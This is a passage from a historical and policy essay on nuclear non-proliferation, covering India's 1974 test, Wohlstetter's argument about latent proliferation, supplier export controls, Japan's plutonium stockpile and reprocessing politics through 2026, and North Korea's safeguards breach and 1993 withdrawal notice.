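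This defence was self-serving but not absurd, since Article V of the NPT recognised peaceful uses of nuclear explosions. India had agreed to use the heavy water for research into, and use of, atomic energy for peaceful purposes. The National Security Archive reports that India insisted this left it free to make nuclear explosives. The suppliers' warnings recorded only their own interpretation. The United States relied on a similarly weak, one-sided statement in March 1974, when it attached a note to its agreement with Spain ruling out any nuclear explosive, whatever its intended use. Only the Americans signed the note.

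Even a perfect inspector could not have verified India's promise of peaceful use, because a nuclear device for digging a canal is also a bomb. Inspection could have established that India had made an explosive, but not what India wanted it for. In 2006, 32 years after the test, Dawn reported a statement by the proliferation analyst Joseph Cirincione that India now admits it was testing a weapon design.

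The NPT had dealt with this problem by banning all nuclear explosive devices, but the ban applied only to the treaty's parties and only to the last step, making a device. A party that had separated plutonium but not yet made a device still relied on the same claim of peaceful purpose.

### How to approach a bomb without breaking the rules

Albert Wohlstetter's "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" appeared in *Foreign Policy* in winter 1976, and Sokolski reprinted it in 2010. Wohlstetter began by observing that the hard part of making a bomb is getting the fissile material. A government can design the weapon and test its non-nuclear parts while it accumulates the material, and nuclear cooperation agreements did not forbid that work.

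Civilian nuclear power can then supply the material in forms that are increasingly easy to use in weapons. Wohlstetter was most worried about plutonium recycling, in which a country separates plutonium from used fuel and mixes it with uranium to make new fuel. He estimated, in 1970s dollars, how much less a weapon would cost a country that already recycled plutonium.

| Where the plutonium is | What remains to be done | Cost of the facility |
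|---|---|---|
| Used uranium fuel | Separate it by remote control behind heavy shielding | $75 million to $100 million |
| Fresh mixed plutonium and uranium fuel | Separate it in an ordinary laboratory, without heavy shielding | About $235,000 |
| Already separated, as an oxide or nitrate | Turn it into metal in a glove box, in no more than a week | About $1.4 million |

The first two facilities produce plutonium nitrate, so their output would still have to go through the third. But a country with fresh mixed fuel could skip the most expensive step without owning a reprocessing plant. Wohlstetter complained that many proposals of the time would have banned separation in non-nuclear-weapon states but still let those states import this fuel.

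Safeguards verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material, and a state that lawfully stockpiles plutonium has diverted nothing. Inspectors could account for every gram while the country moved closer to a bomb. If the government then seized the stockpile for weapons, inspectors would report a violation, but the report would be useful only if other governments had time to act on it. Wohlstetter therefore concluded that nobody can effectively safeguard material that is weeks, days or hours from use in a bomb.

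A government also need not plan any of this. In Wohlstetter's words, it "can change its mind or it can make up its mind later". Because most of the steps towards a weapon are lawful and have a civilian justification, a smaller crisis might be enough to make it take the rest. Its neighbours can see this too, and may want stocks of their own. Eldon Greenberg, in another chapter of Sokolski's volume, calls this kind of build-up "latent proliferation".

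Wohlstetter argued that under the rules of 1976, a state that had promised not to make a bomb could lawfully be closer to exploding one than the United States had been in the spring of 1947. The world then considered the United States the only nuclear power, but its bombs were in pieces in crates, and it had no skilled teams to assemble them. A skilled team would have needed several days.

His opening claim that many countries could come "within hours of a bomb" is true only of a government that has plutonium in the right form and has finished all other preparations. For separated plutonium oxide, he estimated up to a week, and the IAEA now assumes one to three weeks. His argument still holds, because a few weeks is very little time for governments to confirm a diversion, agree on a response and carry it out.

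### The evidence on plutonium and exports

Many people in the nuclear industry rejected Wohlstetter's premise because they believed that plutonium from power reactors made poor bombs. Fuel that stays in a reactor for long accumulates plutonium-240, which emits neutrons and can start a bomb's chain reaction too early. French, German and Swedish officials and experts cited this as a reason not to worry. The belief went back to the 1946 hope that operators could "denature" plutonium.

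Wohlstetter answered with a declassified memorandum that Oppenheimer wrote in July 1945, a week after the first nuclear test. Oppenheimer estimated that the bomb later dropped on Nagasaki, even with its very pure plutonium, had a 12 percent chance of giving less than its best yield, a 6 percent chance of giving less than 5,000 tons of TNT equivalent, and a 2 percent chance of giving less than 1,000 tons. He thought the yield should not fall much below 1,000 tons unless the bomb malfunctioned. More plutonium-240 makes an early detonation more likely, but according to Wohlstetter it does not lower this minimum much, and a 1,000-ton explosion has a lethal area of nearly a square mile.

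The damage also falls more slowly than the yield, because the area that blast destroys varies with the yield to the power of two thirds. A bomb that yields one kiloton instead of eight still destroys a quarter of the area. An advanced military might find this unpredictability unacceptable, but a government that wanted a last-resort threat against a city probably would not.

Operators can also get purer plutonium by taking the fuel out early, which is uneconomic but not illegal. In the early 1970s leaking fuel rods forced an American utility to empty its Dresden-2 reactor ahead of schedule. Wohlstetter counted nearly 100 bombs' worth of plutonium in that fuel. His figures add up to 454 kilograms, enough for about 57 bombs at the IAEA's 8 kilograms each, so he was assuming less plutonium per bomb.

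He could also show that exporters were supplying weapons-usable material for research. Between mid-1968 and early 1976, the United States sent Japan 697 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 104 kilograms of separated plutonium. It sent West Germany 2,710 kilograms of the uranium and 349 kilograms of the plutonium. Meanwhile, it was refusing to export the plants that make such material, even though the material itself would bring a country closer to a bomb than a plant would.

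The evidence is much weaker on whether countries would use these capabilities. Wohlstetter knew that earlier alarms had been wrong, including a well-known study around 1960 that suggested there might be ten new nuclear powers within five years. He thought the forecasters had neglected political will, alliances and cost. He acknowledged that his own counts of countries that might have plutonium by 1985 assumed governments would carry out plans they had not firmly committed to. He showed that countries were getting closer to being able to build a bomb, but he had no measure of how much this raised the chance that a government would build one.

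### Energy, and the secret route

Advocates of reprocessing replied that countries needed the plutonium for energy. *Reconciling Energy Needs and Non-Proliferation* (Batista, Van Doren and colleagues, 1979) presents both sides of the argument in papers from a May 1979 conference in Bonn. Paulo Nogueira Batista of Brazil argued that uranium deposits were even more geographically concentrated than oil, and that fast breeder reactors fuelled with plutonium could extract 60 to 70 times as much energy from uranium.

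Charles Van Doren of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency answered that this was a reason to store used fuel rather than reprocess it immediately. Stored fuel becomes less radioactive and easier to separate, and burning its plutonium in ordinary reactors would waste material that breeders might one day need. Wohlstetter had calculated that even if separation cost nothing, recycling would change the price of nuclear electricity by only 1 or 2 percent. He also thought the uranium shortage came largely from bad forecasts. In 1970 the US Atomic Energy Commission had predicted 300 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 1985, but by 1976 officials expected 145 or less.

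Van Doren and Wohlstetter made the stronger argument about cost, but a low average price does little to reassure a government that fears an embargo. Wohlstetter proposed selling low enriched uranium at non-discriminatory prices to any country that gave up enrichment, reprocessing and stocks of weapons-usable material. In 1974, however, the United States had stopped accepting new foreign orders for enrichment because it overestimated domestic demand. By Wohlstetter's own account, this set off a rush by other countries to build enrichment plants independent of the United States.

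Others replied that restricting civilian plutonium would achieve little, because a government that wanted a bomb could build a reactor specially for it, in secret or under the pretext of research. India's test supports this argument, since its plutonium came from a research reactor rather than a power station. Wohlstetter responded that a country that already has a power reactor pays only the extra cost of extracting the plutonium, and avoids the diplomatic damage of an open weapons project. His argument is persuasive for an undecided government, but less so for a determined one, which tighter civilian rules would push towards a secret plant. Tighter rules would still help if the plant were discovered, because the plant would itself be a violation.

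### The suppliers agree on restraint

After the test, Canada stopped supplying India with reactor fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union replaced Canada as supplier, according to the National Security Archive. A supplier acting alone could lose the business without stopping the programme. Several exporting countries therefore began meeting in 1975, in a group that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It had fifteen members by September 1977, the date of its guidelines, according to *Guidelines for nuclear transfers, the Nuclear Suppliers' Group* (2010).

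The IAEA published the guidelines in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), along with letters from the fifteen governments. Most of the letters gave as one reason for adopting the guidelines the need to remove safeguards "from the field of commercial competition". The group drew up a "trigger list" of items that a supplier should export only under safeguards, and only if the buyer formally excluded any use resulting in a nuclear explosive device. A buyer could therefore no longer justify an explosion by calling it peaceful, as India had in 1974. Plants that a buyer later built with transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology also needed safeguards.

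The rule on enrichment and reprocessing plants was softer. Suppliers "should exercise restraint" in transferring them, and should encourage buyers to accept multinational plants instead of national ones. If a supplier exported an enrichment plant, the buyer had to agree not to enrich above 20 percent without the supplier's consent. The United States had argued for a ban on such exports but did not get one. Each government could decide what "restraint" meant until the group replaced the term with detailed criteria in 2011.

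Each government announced that it would follow the guidelines, which were not a treaty, and several added qualifications. Italy wrote that the guidelines could not limit its rights and obligations under Article IV. The Soviet Union and three of its allies wanted to sell only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, but the common text required safeguards only on the exports and related plants.

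Under American pressure, France dropped its plans to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Taiwan, but West Germany went ahead with a sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil. Wohlstetter thought Washington had weakened its own case by never explaining a consistent policy, which let the Germans dismiss its objections as those of a sore loser.

### Washington turns against reprocessing

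American policy changed most at home. In October 1976 President Ford said that reprocessing should go ahead only if the world could overcome the proliferation risks. In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing and plutonium recycling indefinitely. His decision meant that a nearly complete plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, could not open, though its owners had already spent about $250 million on it.

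In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which tightened the terms of 123 agreements, the cooperation agreements that section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires before major nuclear exports. A non-nuclear-weapon state now had to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities and get American consent to reprocess US-supplied fuel. When deciding on such requests, officials had to give "foremost consideration" to whether they would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the state could make a bomb. This was Wohlstetter's test, but the law left officials to apply it case by case, as they were already doing with Japan's plant at Tokai.

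European suppliers objected. *Breaking the rules without quite stopping the bomb* describes an "intense controversy" with Washington over plutonium and exports to developing countries, which began under Ford and continued under Carter. In October 1977 Carter's government launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), a joint technical study that it hoped would persuade other countries.

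Skjoldebrand's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* reports that the evaluation eventually involved 66 countries and 134 working-group meetings. India co-chaired the working group on the supply of fuel and heavy water, three years after its nuclear test. The participants agreed at the start that the evaluation was not a negotiation and that its results would not bind them.

In February 1980 the final conference found that governments could and should take effective measures to minimise proliferation "without jeopardizing energy supplies" or the development of peaceful nuclear energy. The participants had said almost the same in their opening communiqué. The reports made no policy recommendations and did not endorse the American view that countries should put off reprocessing. *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (Donnelly, 1980) discusses how the results diverged from Washington's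 policy. According to an NRC document, the American delegate said that the United States could still "prudently defer" any commitment to a plutonium economy. After two years of technical work, the participants had not settled whether a country should accept a risk to its energy supply to reduce a risk of proliferation.

### What developing countries thought they had lost

In Bonn, Batista argued that the controls broke a bargain. He said non-nuclear-weapon states had accepted safeguards in the late 1950s in exchange for nuclear energy. About ten years later they had renounced nuclear weapons in return for full access to civilian technology under inspection, though they received no security guarantees or firm commitments to disarm. Now, he said, the suppliers were refusing them enrichment and reprocessing even under full safeguards, while the nuclear-weapon states went on making plutonium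 for weapons.

Russell Fox, an Australian judge, gave the exporters' reply. He argued that no country had yet acquired an inalienable right to a commodity that another country produced, and that suppliers had to be satisfied in advance that buyers would not put their exports to military use. He added that a country's ability to make weapons quickly could frighten its neighbours, even if it had no intention of making them. Van Doren's case against early reprocessing provided the rest of the reply, that developing countries were not yet losing anything they needed.

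Fox had a strong legal case, because the drafters of Article IV had rejected a duty to supply, and the guidelines did not forbid any country to build its own plant. Brazil was also poorly placed to complain, because it had not joined the NPT and so was claiming the treaty's benefits without accepting its main obligation.

The complaint about unequal treatment was fair. The United States had authorised its companies to offer Japan a reprocessing plant in 1972, and South Korea noticed that it could not get the same. Suppliers' new caution mainly affected countries that still had to buy the technology, while those that already had fuel plants or rich allies kept most of their options. Wohlstetter mocked exporters who read into the NPT a natural right to "Life, Liberty, and the Pursuit of Plutonium". But he also wanted the United States to delay plutonium separation at home, because it could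 hardly persuade others that plutonium was too dangerous for civilian use while planning to use it itself.

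## 1977–2026: Japan, a latent nuclear state within the rules

Japan has kept more nuclear options open than any other non-nuclear-weapon state. It enriches uranium, has separated plutonium on its own soil, and owns about 44 tonnes of the separated material. Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil also enrich uranium, but none of them separates plutonium today. Japan does all of this under IAEA inspection, and nobody has produced evidence that it diverted material to a weapon.

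### The fight over Tokai

Japan has almost no oil, gas or uranium. From the 1950s its planners hoped to reduce its dependence on imported fuel by separating plutonium from used reactor fuel and burning it in breeder reactors. A state corporation built a reprocessing plant with French technology at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo. The plant was nearly ready to start when President Carter turned against reprocessing in April 1977.

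The United States had enriched the uranium in most of the fuel, although it had not sold Japan the plant. Under the two countries' 1968 cooperation agreement, Japan could reprocess that fuel only if both governments determined that inspectors could safeguard the work effectively. The Carter administration could therefore stop Tokai by declining to agree.

Japanese negotiators appealed to Article IV, especially its promise of no discrimination. Japan had ratified the NPT only in June 1976, six years after signing it, partly because of worries that membership would leave it worse off than West Germany. Less than a year later, Washington was asking Japan to shelve a finished plant, though the United States had no comparable veto over reprocessing in western Europe.

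The two governments compromised in September 1977. Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years, and it postponed a plant for turning the recovered plutonium into pure plutonium oxide. It later adopted a process that mixes the plutonium with uranium before making powder, so anyone who wanted the plutonium for a bomb would have to separate it again. The United States kept extending its permission, and Tokai reprocessed more than 1,100 tonnes of fuel before it stopped in the 2000s.

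Article IV gave Japan good grounds for complaint, but it did not decide the dispute. Washington had leverage through a supply contract, and Japan had leverage because it was an important ally and the plant already existed. South Korea and Taiwan were American allies too, but Washington had stopped their purchases of French plants before delivery.

### Permission for thirty years

The US–Japan nuclear cooperation agreement that took effect in July 1988 replaced the repeated requests with advance consent for thirty years. Japan could reprocess American-origin fuel, send it to Britain and France for reprocessing, and bring the plutonium home. The consent also covered plants Japan had not yet built, as long as they met agreed safeguards arrangements. Either government could suspend it to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or a threat to its own national security.

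The 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act required American officials to consider whether they would have timely warning if plutonium were diverted to weapons. With advance consent, they made that judgment only once, for three decades of plutonium. Critics in Congress objected that nobody could know in 1988 how well inspectors would measure the output of a large plant that did not yet exist. Supporters thought that a reliable ally deserved predictable rules, and that Washington could still intervene if Japan changed course.

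The agreement has continued since its initial thirty-year term ended in July 2018, but either side can now end it on six months' notice. This gives the United States more leverage over Japan's fuel cycle than it had during that term. Also in July 2018, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a policy of reducing the plutonium stockpile.

### A plant that keeps not opening

Japan's nuclear companies concentrated the next generation of plants at Rokkasho, a village in the northern prefecture of Aomori. An enrichment plant there has operated since 1992. The reprocessing plant next to it has been less successful. Construction began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rokkasho redux* (2024), trial runs with real used fuel between 2006 and 2008 exposed problems in the process that turns the waste into glass. The Fukushima accident followed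 in 2011, and safety rules then became stricter.

Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) counts 27 postponements of the Rokkasho plant's completion. The official date is now the end of March 2027. Aomori's governor expects the plant to miss it, while the government insists that the date stands. Even on the official schedule, the operator would recover its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium only between October 2027 and March 2028, and would reach 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). At full design capacity, the plant would separate 6.6 tonnes a year (Takubo and von Hippel, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*, 2023). That is more than 800 significant quantities, the IAEA's 8-kilogram measure of the plutonium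 needed for one bomb.

Japan has no obvious use for that much plutonium. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected the power companies to use about 0.7 tonnes in fiscal 2026, all at one power station. The commercial breeder reactors that were supposed to consume the rest were never built. Engineers are dismantling the prototype, Monju, and the smaller experimental reactor Joyo has been idle since 2007. In April 2026 Joyo's operator, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, postponed its restart again without giving a new date, as reported in Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again*. The agency holds 3.6 tonnes of research plutonium and plans to use none of it before fiscal 2029, according to its *Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan* (2026).

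The official reasons for continuing to reprocess fuel, given in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy*, are that it uses uranium more efficiently and reduces the volume and toxicity of the waste. Suspicious neighbours say that Japan wants the plutonium for bombs. Another explanation, which deserves more attention than it gets, is storage. The Associated Press' *Japan reactor restart sparks fresh fears over nuclear waste storage* (2026) reports that Japan is running out of room for used fuel. Aomori accepted fuel from the power stations because Rokkasho would reprocess it, and under a 1998 agreement the operator must remove the fuel if the project fails. Cancelling the plant could therefore send the fuel back to reactor sites that have no room for it, and might force some reactors to close.

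Delay, by contrast, has little effect on the people in charge. The power companies pay a yearly reprocessing fee whether or not the plant runs and, according to the Bulletin's article, pass it on to their customers. These incentives would keep the plutonium project alive even if no official had ever thought about a bomb, so its poor economics are weaker evidence of hedging than they would usually be.

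### What Japan owns, and where it is

Japan publishes its plutonium holdings every year. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives the latest figures, for the end of 2025. The last column shows each holding divided by 8 kilograms.

| Location | Separated plutonium, end of 2025 | Approximate significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9,911 kg | 1,240 |
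| United Kingdom | 21,693 kg | 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 kg | 1,600 |
| Total | 44,392 kg | 5,550 |

Chinese commentators prefer to cite Japan's total plutonium stockpile. *Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, equates it to about 5,500 warheads. But 78 percent of the plutonium is in Europe, and Britain and France would be very unlikely to return it to a Japanese government that wanted a bomb. The amount within Japan's reach is about 1,240 significant quantities. That is still far more than any plausible arsenal would need, so the exaggeration makes little practical difference.

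Japan's total plutonium stock did not change in 2025, because the country neither separated any plutonium nor used any in a reactor. But the amount inside Japan rose by 15 percent after 1.3 tonnes arrived from France in finished fuel. The civilian plan calls for such shipments, though they temporarily put more plutonium within the government's reach. Nearly half of Japan's plutonium is held in Britain and has no clear route to a reactor, because the British plant that was meant to turn it into fuel closed in 2011.

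Other non-nuclear-weapon states have largely given up civilian plutonium. The Cabinet Office's list of reported holdings at the end of 2024 shows none for Germany, less than 50 kilograms for Belgium and less than two for Switzerland. It marks China's holdings as "Unreported", though China helped to set up the reporting system in the 1990s. The missing report weakens China's standing to complain about secrecy, but its complaint may still be valid.

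The government says its plutonium report is more detailed than international guidelines require. But Matsukubo, a Japanese critic, objects in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory* that officials now combine the holdings of the two main operators, where they once listed each plant and process. He expects the combined figures to obscure more once Rokkasho starts operating.

### Would this plutonium work in a bomb?

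Japan's plutonium comes from ordinary power reactors, so only about two thirds of it consists of the isotopes that fission most readily. For decades, people in the Japanese nuclear industry argued that such plutonium was useless for weapons, or at least so unattractive that no sensible government would try to use it in them. European officials had made the same argument, and Wohlstetter had answered them in 1976.

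The US Department of Energy rejected the first claim in 1997, as Wohlstetter had. It went further than him, concluding that a state with an advanced design could make reliable weapons from this plutonium, not only crude ones with a yield of about a kiloton.

The second claim is more reasonable. A government that wanted a dependable missile force, and had a few years, would probably make purer plutonium. But it could also use power-reactor plutonium for an early, crude weapon while it built something better. The purity of the plutonium therefore affects what kind of arsenal Japan could have and how soon, but it doesn't make the existing stock harmless.

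Japan has also given up material better suited to weapons. In 2016 it shipped 331 kilograms of plutonium, much of it weapons-grade, and some highly enriched uranium from a research facility at Tokai to the United States. Foreign suppliers, mainly the United States and Britain, had provided this material for reactor experiments. If Japan had been trying to maintain the fastest route to a bomb, it would have had good reason to keep it.

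### From overnight to five years

Published estimates of how long Japan would need to make a weapon differ widely. Joe Biden, then US vice president, said in 2016 that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight". He was recounting how he had urged China's president, Xi Jinping, to help restrain North Korea, so he had good reason to make it sound quick. NBC News reported in 2014 that some estimates put the time at six months.

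The longest of the well-known estimates came from inside the Japanese government. In December 2006 the *Sankei Shimbun*, a conservative newspaper, described an internal document that concluded a prototype small warhead would take three to five years, several hundred engineers and 200 to 300 billion yen (roughly $2 billion at the time). The document reportedly treated the existing civilian plutonium as unsuitable, so its schedule included new facilities to make weapons-grade material.

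These estimates are for different things. Six months is plausible for a crude device if Japan uses the plutonium it has and the engineering goes well. The IAEA's planning figure of one to three weeks applies only if Japan has already prepared its workshops and the rest of the weapon, and nobody has shown that it has. Three to five years may be reasonable for a compact warhead made from new material. None of these figures includes the time to build a force that could survive a Chinese or Russian attack, which would need submarines or mobile missiles, command systems and probably tests. Japan builds good solid-fuel space rockets, which would help, but it has no convenient site for a nuclear test.

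All of these schedules also start at the moment of decision. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, argued in *International Security* in 2011 that the decision itself would be slow, because Japanese nuclear policy has accumulated many players who can block it, including regulators, power companies and prefectural governors. The lawful plant at Rokkasho, for example, is still unfinished after thirty-three years, so the government might have trouble building an unlawful one quickly, though a national emergency could remove obstacles that ordinary politics leaves in place.

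### What officials studied, and what they said

Japanese leaders have thought seriously about nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and three months later Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told President Lyndon Johnson that he personally felt Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did. Johnson promised that the United States would defend Japan. In December 1967 Sato announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Parliament endorsed the principles in 1971 but never made them law.

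Between 1967 and 1970, a group of scholars studied the nuclear option for the cabinet's intelligence office. They thought Japan could make a small number of plutonium bombs, but advised against it. The weapons would be expensive, alarm the neighbours and damage the alliance with the United States, and they would do little to protect a crowded country that a few bombs could destroy. In 1995 the Defense Agency also concluded that Japan would lose more than it gained from nuclear weapons, even if the alliance and the NPT had both broken down, largely because a trading nation depends so heavily on international stability.

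A Foreign Ministry policy paper of September 1969 is much harder to reconcile with purely peaceful intentions. It recommended that Japan not possess nuclear weapons for the time being, but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them. Global Times quotes the passage as proof of an undeclared fourth principle. The paper is real, and Japanese newspapers had reported it by 1994. It plainly recommended hedging, but it was one ministry's planning paper, and the plans for breeders and reprocessing were more than ten years older.

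Later politicians occasionally said similar things in public. In 2002 Ichiro Ozawa, an opposition leader, said that Japan had enough plutonium in its power stations for several thousand warheads and could easily make them. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, who became prime minister in 2024, argued for keeping nuclear power partly because the ability to build a warhead quickly was a tacit deterrent. In 2012 parliament added "national security" to the aims listed in the Atomic Energy Basic Act. The government denied any military intention, and the act still limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes.

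Ishiba's argument explains why the ambiguity persists. A civilian programme can deter rivals without any secret work, because they can count the plutonium themselves. But the fact that later politicians found this use for the programme does not show why their predecessors built it. Most of the people running it probably wanted energy or needed somewhere to put the used fuel, though some officials were probably glad that it also gave Japan the option of building weapons.

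### The argument under Takaichi

Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since October 2025, had long wanted to revise the third principle, which keeps other countries' nuclear weapons out of Japan. In December 2025 Japanese media reported that an official in her office had told journalists that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons. The government replied that it still upheld the principles. In Hiroshima on 6 August 2026 Takaichi repeated that she maintained them "as a policy direction", according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Vows to Maintain 3 Nonnuclear Principles*, but she would not discuss what a coming revision of three security documents might contain.

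By October Takaichi was telling parliament that there was "still room for discussion" about the wording, according to *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua that relayed the *Nikkei* newspaper. Her defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, had been calling since July for a debate "without taboo". In November a senior official said the documents should state an exception allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies, according to Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026). The ruling parties planned to finish the revision by the end of the year.

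The exception would depart less from past policy than it seems to. In a secret 1969 agreement, Sato himself accepted that American nuclear weapons could return to Okinawa in a crisis. In March 2010 Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada, from a rival party, told parliament that if Japan's security depended on a port call by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to decide and then explain its decision to the public. Takaichi's government would turn this position into written policy.

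China and North Korea describe the proposal as a step towards a Japanese bomb. Fakti.bg's *Pyongyang*, a Bulgarian news report on North Korea's accusation, notes that Japan has not decided to build one and still officially supports the NPT. The proposal could even be evidence against a Japanese bomb, because a government that wants American weapons available in a crisis is relying on the alliance rather than preparing to replace it.

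Two other proposals matter more for latency than they may appear to. The government may delete a reference to the three non-nuclear principles from its arms-export rules, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). The deletion would not change Japan's physical capability, but it would make the next change of policy a little easier. The coalition is also discussing nuclear-powered submarines. A state may withdraw submarine fuel from ordinary safeguards, so inspectors would need special arrangements for part of a programme that is now entirely open to them.

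### What restrains Japan

People who regard Japan as a success can point to nearly fifty years of evidence since Tokai opened. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the IAEA again concluded in June 2026 that all of the country's nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. But in 2003 Japanese officials acknowledged that Tokai's records and measurements differed by 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 26 significant quantities, accumulated over 25 years. They later reduced the gap to 59 kilograms by correcting their estimates of how much plutonium the fuel had contained and how much had gone into waste. Nobody has shown that any plutonium was taken, but accounting alone could not rule it out, so confidence that none was taken rested partly on trust in Japan.

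Other states can cite Japan as a precedent, even if they cannot easily earn the same trust. Iranian officials have often pointed to Japan when claiming a right to enrich, and South Korea asks why its nuclear agreement with the United States allows it less than Japan's does. Neither argument depends on proving that Japan is hedging. If inspection makes 9.9 tonnes of plutonium acceptable in Japan, governments that refuse a smaller stock in another non-nuclear-weapon state have to explain what else distinguishes the two countries. They can point to Iran's record of concealment, but they will find it harder to justify treating South Korea differently from Japan.

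The most important difference is probably the American alliance. The United States has nuclear weapons and keeps troops in Japan, and it promised to protect the country when a Japanese prime minister seemed most tempted to seek nuclear weapons. Public opinion also matters. Most Japanese have consistently opposed having nuclear weapons, and the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is part of ordinary education. A worldwide treaty can't supply an alliance like this or create that public opposition. It can include a promise to help a threatened member, but the nuclear powers will not station troops in 180 countries to make the promise credible.

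A treaty could reproduce some of the other restraints. Japan imports its uranium, and under the 1988 agreement the United States can demand the return of material and equipment it supplied if Japan explodes a nuclear device. Other governments could put similar terms in every supply contract. They could also keep plutonium in a third country until a reactor needs it, as Britain and France do for Japan, though that arrangement was mostly unplanned.

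They could also limit stocks, but they would have to word the limit carefully. Japan's policy is to hold no plutonium "without specific purposes", and it has accumulated 44 tonnes under that policy because fuel for a future reactor counts as a specific purpose. A limit in kilograms would be harder to meet just by planning a use for the plutonium.

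## 1985–2006: North Korea builds capability inside the treaty and leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. No other state has left the treaty. In 2004, President George W. Bush said North Korea and Iran were exploiting a "loophole" in the NPT. He was only partly right about North Korea, because it could have obtained most of what it needed for a bomb without the treaty.

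### Six years without a safeguards agreement

The Soviet Union helped North Korea start its nuclear programme in the late 1950s. It trained scientists and supplied a small research reactor for a complex at Yongbyon, north of the capital. North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974, which a state can do without joining the NPT. In 1977 it accepted safeguards on the research reactor because the Soviet Union wanted them, according to Carrel-Billiard and Wing (2010).

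The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* dates a second, "indigenous" phase of North Korea's nuclear program from 1979, when the country began building a 5-megawatt (electric) reactor. The reactor ran on natural uranium, so North Korea didn't need an enrichment plant to fuel it.

North Korea joined the NPT because it wanted Soviet power reactors, which Moscow reportedly would not supply otherwise. The reactors never arrived (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). Under Article III, a new party has eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. North Korea took more than six years and set political conditions in the meantime, mainly that the United States remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea. The United States did so in 1991.

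The safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. North Korea had been running the 5-megawatt reactor since 1986 and had started work on two much larger reactors and a reprocessing plant. No inspector had visited any of them. Other governments complained, but the treaty has no penalty for a late agreement.

North Korea sent the IAEA its first declaration in May 1992. Until then the agency had officially known only about the research reactor and a small test assembly. The declaration listed the new reactors, a fuel factory and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was the reprocessing plant. Fischer estimates that the middle-sized reactor, due for completion in 1995, could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

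The NPT did not forbid any of these plants, and under the Foster criteria North Korea could lawfully reprocess fuel. But the plant at Yongbyon violated a joint declaration North Korea had signed with South Korea in January 1992, in which both promised not to have reprocessing or enrichment plants.

### Plutonium that did not match the records

North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said it had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single run in 1990 and had never separated any more.

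Inspectors can check such a story by dating the separated plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium at a known rate. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. Waste and plutonium from the same run should also match in composition. The IAEA's analyses indicated several runs instead of one, and the waste did not match the plutonium. North Korea's declaration was therefore false, but the analyses could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

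More nuclear waste might have settled the question, and American satellite images showed two undeclared structures of the kind that usually hold it. North Korea, which had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage, said they were military sites and refused access. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a "special inspection", which lets the agency ask for access to places a state has not declared. North Korea refused again, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

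On 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to ask, but not order, North Korea to comply. Bunn and Rhinelander write in *NPT Withdrawal* that most members appeared ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no weapons, but China refused. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend it.

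Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the NPT exposed North Korea's violations, even though it could not stop the country from leaving. They are replying to the view, often expressed, that North Korea proves the treaty failed. Their argument holds for 1992, when inspectors used less than 100 grams of plutonium and some waste to catch a false declaration within months of their first visit. The Security Council was much less effective, because it knew of the breach but could not agree on a forceful response.

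### The 1994 freeze and what it cost

In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor. IAEA inspectors had wanted to record each rod's position and measure how long it had been in use. This would have shown whether the fuel was the reactor's first load, as North Korea claimed, or whether operators had removed an earlier load and perhaps extracted its plutonium. North Korea rejected their plan and removed the rods so quickly that nobody could reconstruct the reactor's history.

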